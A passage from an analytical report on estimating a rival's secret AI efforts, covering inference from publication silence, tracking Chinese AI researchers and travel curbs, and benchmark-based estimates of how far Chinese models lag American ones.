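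American analysts could not draw the same inference from Soviet silence. Soviet physicists had published important papers on chain reactions until 1941, when the German invasion stopped most nuclear research, so their silence had an innocent explanation. Two of them submitted a review that year with a sound estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need, but it did not appear until 1983.

After the war, secrecy was normal. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that in the late 1940s the United States knew very little about the Soviet bomb, and that estimates of when it would be ready varied widely. The Americans learned of the first Soviet test, held in August 1949, from a long-range detection system they had only just finished setting up.

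### What silence is worth today

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if a hypothesis about the rival is true than if it is false. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the event is if the hypothesis is true. Silence from an AI laboratory has a low ratio because laboratories with no secret project also go quiet.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a laboratory has joined a secret state project, and the laboratory then stops publishing its methods. Suppose also that the chance of this silence is 80% if the laboratory has joined and 40% if it is only protecting trade secrets. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

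Among 1,000 laboratories like this one, 20 would belong to secret state projects, and 16 of those would be silent. Of the other 980, 392 would be silent for commercial reasons. So 16 of the 408 silent laboratories, or about 4%, would belong to one of these projects. The silence doubles the analyst's estimate from 2% to about 4%, but there is still about a 96% chance that the laboratory is silent for commercial reasons.

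The answer depends heavily on how common innocent silence is. The table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Probability of silence without a secret project | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a secret project after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 40 | 45% |

Flerov's case was close to the bottom row, while American AI companies today are nearer the top row or above it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, partly because of competition. It had also spent six months on safety work and other refinements before the release.

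*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Some also saw pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

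Chinese laboratories are more open, so silence from one should count for more. *Two Loops* (March 2026), by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that firms that do so may still withhold their training data or evaluation systems, so an analyst should track what each laboratory has disclosed in the past. If DeepSeek published a model without its usual long technical report, that would be more surprising than the same omission by a company that had never written one.

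With the numbers in the example, continued publication would cut the estimated chance that a laboratory belongs to a secret project from 2% to 0.7%, while silence would only double it to 4%. These inferences are reliable only if the state doesn't plan for them, and China has good reason to. The Flerov story is well known there. Liu retold it for readers of the state-run Global Times in *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅* ("Halted journals gave away America's atomic bomb plan"). A government that had learned from it could let its scientists go on publishing minor results. If that cut the probability of silence under a secret project from 0.8 to 0.5, silence would raise the analyst's estimate only from 2% to 2.5%.

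### When silence means more

Silence is stronger evidence when no single ordinary decision can explain it. If five leading researchers at one company stop publishing, the company may simply have changed its policy, but that wouldn't explain why five researchers at five different institutions all stopped at once. If each independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing nothing in a given year, the chance that all five publish nothing that year is about one in 3,000.

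That figure holds only if the analyst chose the five researchers in advance. On the same assumption, about 200 of any 1,000 researchers will publish nothing this year, and an analyst could easily pick five of them afterwards and call them a pattern. It is safer to first list people whose skills a secret project would need, and then check whether they stop publishing at the same time, though this won't show where they went.

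Silence on a whole topic is also stronger evidence than silence from one laboratory. If Chinese universities and companies all stopped publishing on how to train a model across several data centres, but kept publishing on image recognition and robotics, commercial secrecy would be a poor explanation, because universities have little to sell and their staff need papers to be promoted. But researchers may also have solved the problem or lost interest in it. Analysts can partly check for this by seeing whether researchers elsewhere dropped the subject too.

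### Databases closed to foreigners

China has made this kind of checking harder. In September 2022 its internet regulator began requiring reviews of major data exports, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* reported that on 1 April 2023 CNKI, a portal that holds an estimated 90% or more of the country's scholarly publications, cut off foreign access to theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census. Overseas users also lost access to Wind, a financial data service, and to the company database Tianyancha. investingLive, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that patent and procurement databases were cut off too.

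The closures covered too many subjects to be good evidence of a secret AI project. A database that closed only its papers on large-scale AI training would be much more suspicious. The closures also had a more ordinary cause. The Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on these sources had alarmed Beijing, and CSET acknowledged being one of the think tanks named.

Still, the restrictions can seriously damage an estimate. Theses are especially useful because students often describe their laboratory's equipment at length. An analyst who finds no recent theses on a subject has to establish whether students stopped writing them or foreigners can no longer see them. A count that spans April 2023 could show a fall in Chinese research that never happened.

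China has reversed some of the restrictions, and others were never complete. The University of California's libraries regained the statistical yearbooks in March 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). C4ADS could still search procurement records up to January 2026 for its study of restricted chips.

### China's own readers

China has a large state system for reading other countries' science. CSET traces it to statutes from 1958 and says it helped develop China's nuclear and other strategic weapons. American agencies mostly use open sources to support secret reporting, but China turns to them first. The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence", and CSET suggests this may help explain the difference in attitude.

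One CSET summary puts the system's size at about 100,000 workers, including field operatives, and another puts it at more than 60,000 open-source collectors and analysts. The two may be counting different jobs. CSET says the United States has no equivalent and recommends creating a national centre, outside the intelligence agencies, to analyse foreign science. CSET does this sort of research itself, so it is not a neutral judge of how much the government needs it.

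A 1991 Chinese manual by Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, veteran intelligence officers who taught the subject, gives a rare inside view. Its best-known claim, as the Taipei Times (1999) reported, is that open sources can supply about 80% of the intelligence China's military needs. But a passage that Information Security News reproduced from The Washington Times attributes the 80% to what people in foreign countries believe, so the figure does not measure what China's collectors had achieved.

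Huo and Wang also criticised the system in the chapter *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, describing about 4,000 intelligence organisations that overlapped, coordinated badly and guarded their own libraries. Staff gathered large amounts of material that hardly anyone used, while people who needed economic information could not get it. Those complaints are 35 years old, but they are a good reason not to measure results by the number of workers.

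Newer centres try to fix the problem with software. A government centre in Shenzhen, approved in 2021, gives researchers across the city free access to six foreign databases, including Nature and ScienceDirect, according to its own description in CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024). It says it uses AI to identify trends in global research and to build profiles of scientists, which it offers to government bodies and companies for recruitment. China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 other institutions unveiled Aocang, a national collection of scientific data for AI systems.

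It is hard to say how much this system has helped China follow American AI. It should be very good at finding published methods quickly, but a large staff doesn't help it find methods that American companies have never published. In their 1991 manual, *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed*, Huo and Wang estimated that two to three years usually passed between a scientist's first partial results and a published document. AI researchers now post papers online much faster, but conversation still has the other advantages that Huo and Wang described. A scientist can answer questions, and will often mention details that never reach the paper.

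## Following researchers

Analysts can sometimes find out where researchers work after they stop publishing. A secret AI project would need people who have already trained large models, and colleagues and competitors might notice if many of them left their jobs. Job changes, returns from abroad and travel bans can therefore be evidence about a government's plans, although most have ordinary explanations.

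### What a move can show

People change jobs for better pay or a nicer city, so one engineer's move from Alibaba to a military university is weak evidence of a secret project. Several similar moves at once are stronger evidence. If eight specialists in linking thousands of chips joined a state institute that had never trained a large model, the institute would probably be planning a big cluster.

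Researchers return to China from abroad too often for any single return to be alarming. Returns are more useful for judging which skills the country has gained, since an engineer who spent five years on a foreign company's training software knows methods that the company never published. Missing profiles are harder to interpret, because people close accounts for privacy and institutions redesign their websites. It would be stranger for a laboratory to delete only the pages of its six best engineers.

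None of these signs might appear if Beijing asks an existing company to do the work. DeepSeek's engineers could start on a secret project at the same desks, and no employment record would change.

### How analysts build the data

| Record | What it can show | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Author records | Where someone worked when a paper came out | Mixing up namesakes; missing people who don't publish |
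| CVs and staff pages | Education, past jobs and dates | Out-of-date pages; omitted jobs |
| Professional networks | Job changes, sometimes within weeks | Abandoned profiles; few users in mainland China |
| Visa and border records | Identity and travel dates | Little information about the work itself |

Outsiders rely mostly on author records because governments don't share their visa data. OpenAlex, a free research catalogue run by a nonprofit, collects the names and institutions printed on papers and uses software to group the papers by author.

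Chinese names make this difficult. 王伟 and 王薇 are different names, but both become "Wang Wei" in English. ORCID, a system that gives each researcher a unique number, would solve the problem if everyone used it, but Zhao and Chen (2025) point out in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* that many scholars have never registered. In May 2026 Rodrigues Lucca, an OpenAlex user, reported pairs of different people sharing one identifier, in *Significant errors in author information*. Merged records can also make several people look like one highly cited researcher. Harzing (2026) showed in *The myth of the academic superstar* that failing to separate people with the same name seriously distorts a ranking of the world's most-cited 1% of academics.

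These errors matter more for warning than for general statistics. Suppose an analyst follows 1,000 researchers, and faulty matching gives 3% of them a false change of employer each year. A secret project that hired ten of them would add ten real moves to 30 false ones. The analyst could still find it, because the real moves would all lead to one institution while the false ones would scatter across many. But if the project gave its recruits different official employers, the pattern would disappear.

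### Who built DeepSeek's models

The best-known public study of this kind is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford. They used OpenAlex to look up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers, and found institutions for 201. Of those, 111 (55%) had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had gone back to China.

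They concluded mainly that China can now produce world-class AI researchers without sending them abroad. They also disputed the popular view, repeated by Zhuang and Zhang in *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war*, that DeepSeek's staff were mostly fresh graduates. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people listed on OpenAI's o1 report. But that compares DeepSeek's core team with everyone OpenAI listed, and the median for all DeepSeek's authors was 249.

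Some of the career histories look wrong. The study records Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and has run a Chinese hedge fund since 2015, so OpenAlex has probably attributed a namesake's papers to him. The American institutions on the list include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston, where so many future language-model engineers are unlikely to have worked. About a quarter of V3's authors worked in data annotation, business or compliance. Many of them have probably published little, so a long academic record under one of their names may well belong to somebody else.

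Mistakenly merging two people's records can add a foreign institution to a career spent entirely in China but can't remove one, so such errors would make the true share of wholly Chinese careers higher than 55%. Stays abroad that produced no papers would make it lower, because someone who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would appear never to have left China. The figures for time spent in America are the most doubtful, because 31 of the 49 researchers with American affiliations appear to have stayed for just one year, and a single misassigned paper could give the same result.

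In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering two more papers and 356 authors. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had wholly Chinese careers. Affiliations were missing for the other 85, almost a quarter of the total, compared with a tenth in the first study. Even if every other record is right, the true share could be anywhere between 41% and 65%, depending on where those 85 had worked. The fall from 55% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the broad conclusion holds up, because even at 41%, well over a hundred of DeepSeek's authors would have had no recorded career outside China.

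The update also suggests that the underlying records are unstable. It again counts 31 people on every paper, and they should be the same 31, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. In 2025, 14 of them appeared to have had wholly Chinese careers, but by 2026 only ten did. It seems more likely that OpenAlex changed which papers it assigned to these core DeepSeek engineers than that four of them gained foreign affiliations in a year.

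The finding is discouraging for anyone trying to give warning, because American universities and employers can help describe their former students and employees but know nothing about an engineer who went straight from Peking University to DeepSeek.

### The lithography prototype

Tracking people should work much better when only one company employs the experts. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It has never sold one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers (Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025)).

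The prototype could generate the right light but had not yet made a working chip. If it does, China could make far better AI chips, and analysts would have to raise their estimates of its future computing power.

| Personnel signal | When | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses from 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for chip experts working abroad | From 2019 | Readers of Chinese policy documents |
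| Huawei recruiters contacting ASML's Chinese staff | From 2020 or earlier | The staff, and anyone they told |
| A state optics institute offering "uncapped" pay to lithography researchers | March 2025 | Anyone who visited its website |
| Eight patents on EUV light sources from a team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology | Over 18 months | Readers of patent filings |
| False names and identity cards for recruits | During the project | Insiders |

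Outsiders could tell that China was trying to build an EUV machine. According to Asia Times, Chinese media had described two teams developing EUV light sources in parallel. But outsiders could not tell how well the work was going, because a team ten years from success would also have advertised for researchers and filed patents. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

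The public therefore learned about the machine most of a year after its completion, from people who knew the project. The project would have been hard to detect from personnel records. The recruits included recently retired engineers, who had no employer to notice their absence, and European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former staff. Inside the compound, the recruits used aliases even with old colleagues. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reported that one prominent China watcher suggested the case was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

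The outcome was better when measured by lead time. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. That gave foreign governments two to five years to respond after the Reuters report. Some agencies may have known earlier, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

A secret AI project would probably be harder to detect through its recruits than a secret lithography project. ASML's former engineers were valuable because almost nobody else understood the machine, but several Chinese companies already employ people who can train a frontier model. An AI project also has no 180-ton machine to copy. Its first visible product might be a finished model, which would leave less time to respond than a prototype that needs years of further work.

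### Travel bans and the Manus sale

In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They were concerned that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress and that the Americans might detain executives as bargaining chips, according to Timsina (2025), *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that this was only advice, from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province.

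The controls became stricter in 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval for any trip abroad (The Edge Singapore's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*). Previously, some private-sector engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, which the Bloomberg text in The Edge Singapore does not mention.

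By September the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips (黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?"), citing Bloomberg). New border rules that took effect that month allow the government to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)).

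Officials reportedly said the 2025 advice was meant to protect secrets. That doesn't explain the restrictions on families, since an executive's children are unlikely to know those secrets. But an executive is more likely to come home if their children are in China, so the restrictions suggest that Beijing is also worried about losing the people themselves, either to foreign employers or to companies they might start abroad.

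The Manus case points to another motive, control over companies. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It began in Beijing, moved to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed in December to be bought by Meta for a reported $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders from Singapore, questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China (Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). In April the agency blocked the sale. By August Manus was independent again (Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026)).

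Beijing acted late if it mainly wanted to keep Manus's technology from Meta. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and Meta had put the technology into some of its products. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, thought Manus might not have been particularly strategic, and that Beijing may have objected to "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company relocates to distance itself from its Chinese origins. Gordon compared the case with earlier crackdowns on Ant Group and Didi, two companies that had also tested regulators' patience.

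Others put more weight on technology and talent. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, thought Beijing was signalling that it would prevent leaks of talent, data and capital in strategic fields (NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026)). Chinese officials had called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. These explanations are compatible, because stopping one founder from selling and leaving also discourages the next. But the founders' exit ban is poor evidence of a general policy on researchers, because China routinely stops people under investigation from leaving. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel curbs were not necessarily connected to Manus.

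These motives would all exist without a crash programme, so the curbs are weak evidence of one. The names on the list would be far more informative. If officials suddenly added dozens of specialists in one technique, including academics whom no foreign company was trying to hire, a desire for secrecy would explain this better than a fear of poaching. Outsiders have not seen the list, and Bloomberg could not establish how many people are on it.

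The curbs also make other personnel evidence less useful. Someone who stops attending foreign conferences may have joined a secret project or may have failed to get permission to travel. American rules can make absences similarly hard to interpret. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, briefly banned submissions from Chinese companies under US sanctions. When a trip is cancelled, foreign analysts lose a chance to talk to the researcher.

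### What suspicion costs

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Some of its cases were serious, such as that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. But many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding and included no charge of spying.

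Several prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a first jury failed to agree. Four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, a year after arresting him. They did win a conviction against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber for lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme, and in 2025 Lieber took a post in Shenzhen. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, its head of national security, said a review had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

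The damage went beyond the defendants. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could be too high for the whole group, but even half those rates would mean a serious loss for American research.

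Such departures can strengthen the rival that officials were trying to contain. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, of being a communist. They kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. China now runs a similar risk with its own engineers. Its travel curbs may persuade ambitious ones to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop.

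Suspicion of Chinese-born scientists in America also harms intelligence work directly. These scientists can often judge quickly whether a new Chinese paper matters, and some hear news from former classmates. They are less likely to share what they know with a government that might treat those ties as evidence against them.

Governments still have good reason to protect sensitive work, as the ASML case shows. The Dutch defence ministry is preparing rules that would make research institutions screen staff who could access sensitive technology. Screening everyone who applies for a particular job is fairer than investigating people by ancestry, and probably more effective, since a spy can have any background. But the ministry also wants to exclude people "at risk of being pressured", which could easily come to mean anyone with parents in China.

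Errors in the data make following individual researchers more dangerous. A wrong match in a study of 223 authors changes a percentage slightly, but in a security file it could misidentify a doctor in Boston as a DeepSeek engineer. An investigator should therefore confirm a person's identity from a second source, such as a thesis or an employer's record, before acting on a name.

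## Testing released models to measure the gap

Chip counts, satellite images and career records are evidence of what a rival might be able to build. Once the rival releases a model, testers can measure its capabilities. Converting their scores into a lag in months requires a lot of judgement, and in 2026 careful testers put leading Chinese models two to eight months behind the frontier.

### From test scores to odds

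In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because five extra points mean more on a hard test than on an easy one, and not every model has taken every test. CAISI therefore borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a model solves a task is

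p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gave each of the five fields equal weight.

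The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI expresses ability in points, and every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task, so V4 Pro's odds were about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's (460/200 = 2.3, and 3^2.3 ≈ 12).

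| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's odds | V4 Pro's odds | V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 8.3 | 89% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.08 | 8% |

A user would hardly notice the difference on easy tasks, but V4 Pro would usually fail on hard ones. The factor of 12 is approximate. In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14, and given the margins of error on the two scores, it could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

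### From points to months

Months are easier for officials to use than points. The conversion is

lag = gap in points ÷ points the American frontier gains each month

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. American models had therefore taken about eight months to advance from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's, gaining roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4 Pro's score (28 points either way) equals only about half a month of progress.

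A comparison with one older model could be a fluke, so CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines start with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and include only models that beat every earlier one from the same country. The lag is how much earlier the American line reached a given level than the Chinese line did. For V4 Pro, this method also gave a lag of about eight months.

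The line smooths over slow periods, such as late 2025, when CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's previous best. It also smooths over sudden jumps, so if Chinese developers began catching up much faster, the line would show it clearly only after several more releases.

### The developer's tests and held-out ones

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then only two months old. CAISI's results may differ partly because it used held-out benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. Public questions can get into a model's training data by accident or design, and developers also tune their models for famous tests. CAISI used two tests that it considered uncontaminated. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen, and CAISI's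 own PortBench requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
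| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |

V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 behind on the private one, as an analyst would expect if exposure to the public questions had raised its score. But it was 39 points behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so whether a test is public can't fully explain the size of the gap. Difficulty also matters, because when every model scores above 90%, as on the science questions, the best one has little room to pull ahead. A cleaner check for contamination would be to write new questions exactly as hard as the old public ones and see which models score lower on them.

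### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and hacking

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and its hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

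The fall in the overall lag from eight months to six is weaker evidence of Chinese progress than it looks. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests they had in common. V4 Pro had done badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI then dropped from its overall calculation.

The hacking result has better support, because British testers using their own tasks matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. In longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

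UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Its range of four to seven months fit the next case well, although the institute had warned against using it as a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, so by that range a similar open-weight model would arrive between August and November. In September, the American developer whose finding the House Homeland Security Committee cited judged that an open-weight Chinese model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building attack tools.

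Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces in tests by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported very different results for its hacking skills.

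| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Software flaws, out of 41, turned into full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench asks a model to build attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The network attack takes place in a simulated company with about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American models finished it in six or seven. The simulation has no defenders, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-protected company.

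The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score depended on ExploitBench alone. Small differences in how testers run a model also affect its score. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. But a shift of a few points would not change the conclusion, because the gap is 44 points.

### The latest results: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* led with the model's score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks. That score was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks.

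Within days, that second result no longer held. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. GPT-6 Astra now scored 57 and K3.1 Pro 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader, Opus 5.5, grew from 3 points to 12, although no model had changed. K3.1 Pro still came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, so Moonshot had reported its result fairly, but it had led with a test that happened to suit its model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

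Artificial Analysis keeps a separate index for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to find when a closed model first matched each open one. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service 12 days earlier, so 52 days is a more accurate measure of how far behind the company was.

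By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops with the next release. An estimate made on launch day, when most of the headlines appear, therefore measures the lag at a low point.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The leading open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, but the two comparisons are not identical, because Amazon also publishes open weights and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

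Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead estimated the gap between open and closed models using data from METR, an American evaluator. METR measures how long tasks would take a person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Open models were therefore behind by log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months.

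| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
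| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open with closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

Some of the disagreement comes from converting scores into months, because the same gap can come out as four, seven or more than eight months. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with 8 points on its own index, and compares this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also calculates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

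This happens partly because progress comes in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). The gap is eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. A fitted trend is fairer because it depends less on when any one company released a model.

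The choice of tests can matter even more. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index of the time and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin then did the same with 18 measures and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka found open models three months behind.

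Stanford's 2026 AI Index made the boldest claim of a small gap, saying that the difference between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. By March, the best American model led by 2.7% in Arena's ratings, but that percentage means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. For example, on CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the difference would fall to 20%, though neither model would solve any more tasks. Arena's ratings are also based on votes for the answer people prefer, and two good models may be almost indistinguishable on everyday questions.

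In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting a single trend is a mistake, because each benchmark is specific to its era. A closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. They found that across three eras, the time open models took to match the era's first closed model roughly halved from one era to the next. This is important evidence of how quickly a new method spreads, but it doesn't measure the lag behind the best model, because the leaders keep improving while others copy their first attempt.

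Overall, the evidence puts China's best released models roughly three to eight months behind on general ability, with a smaller gap in some kinds of programming and a larger one on the newest and hardest tasks. A more exact figure would depend more on the choice of tests than on China's actual position.

### Objections to the official tests

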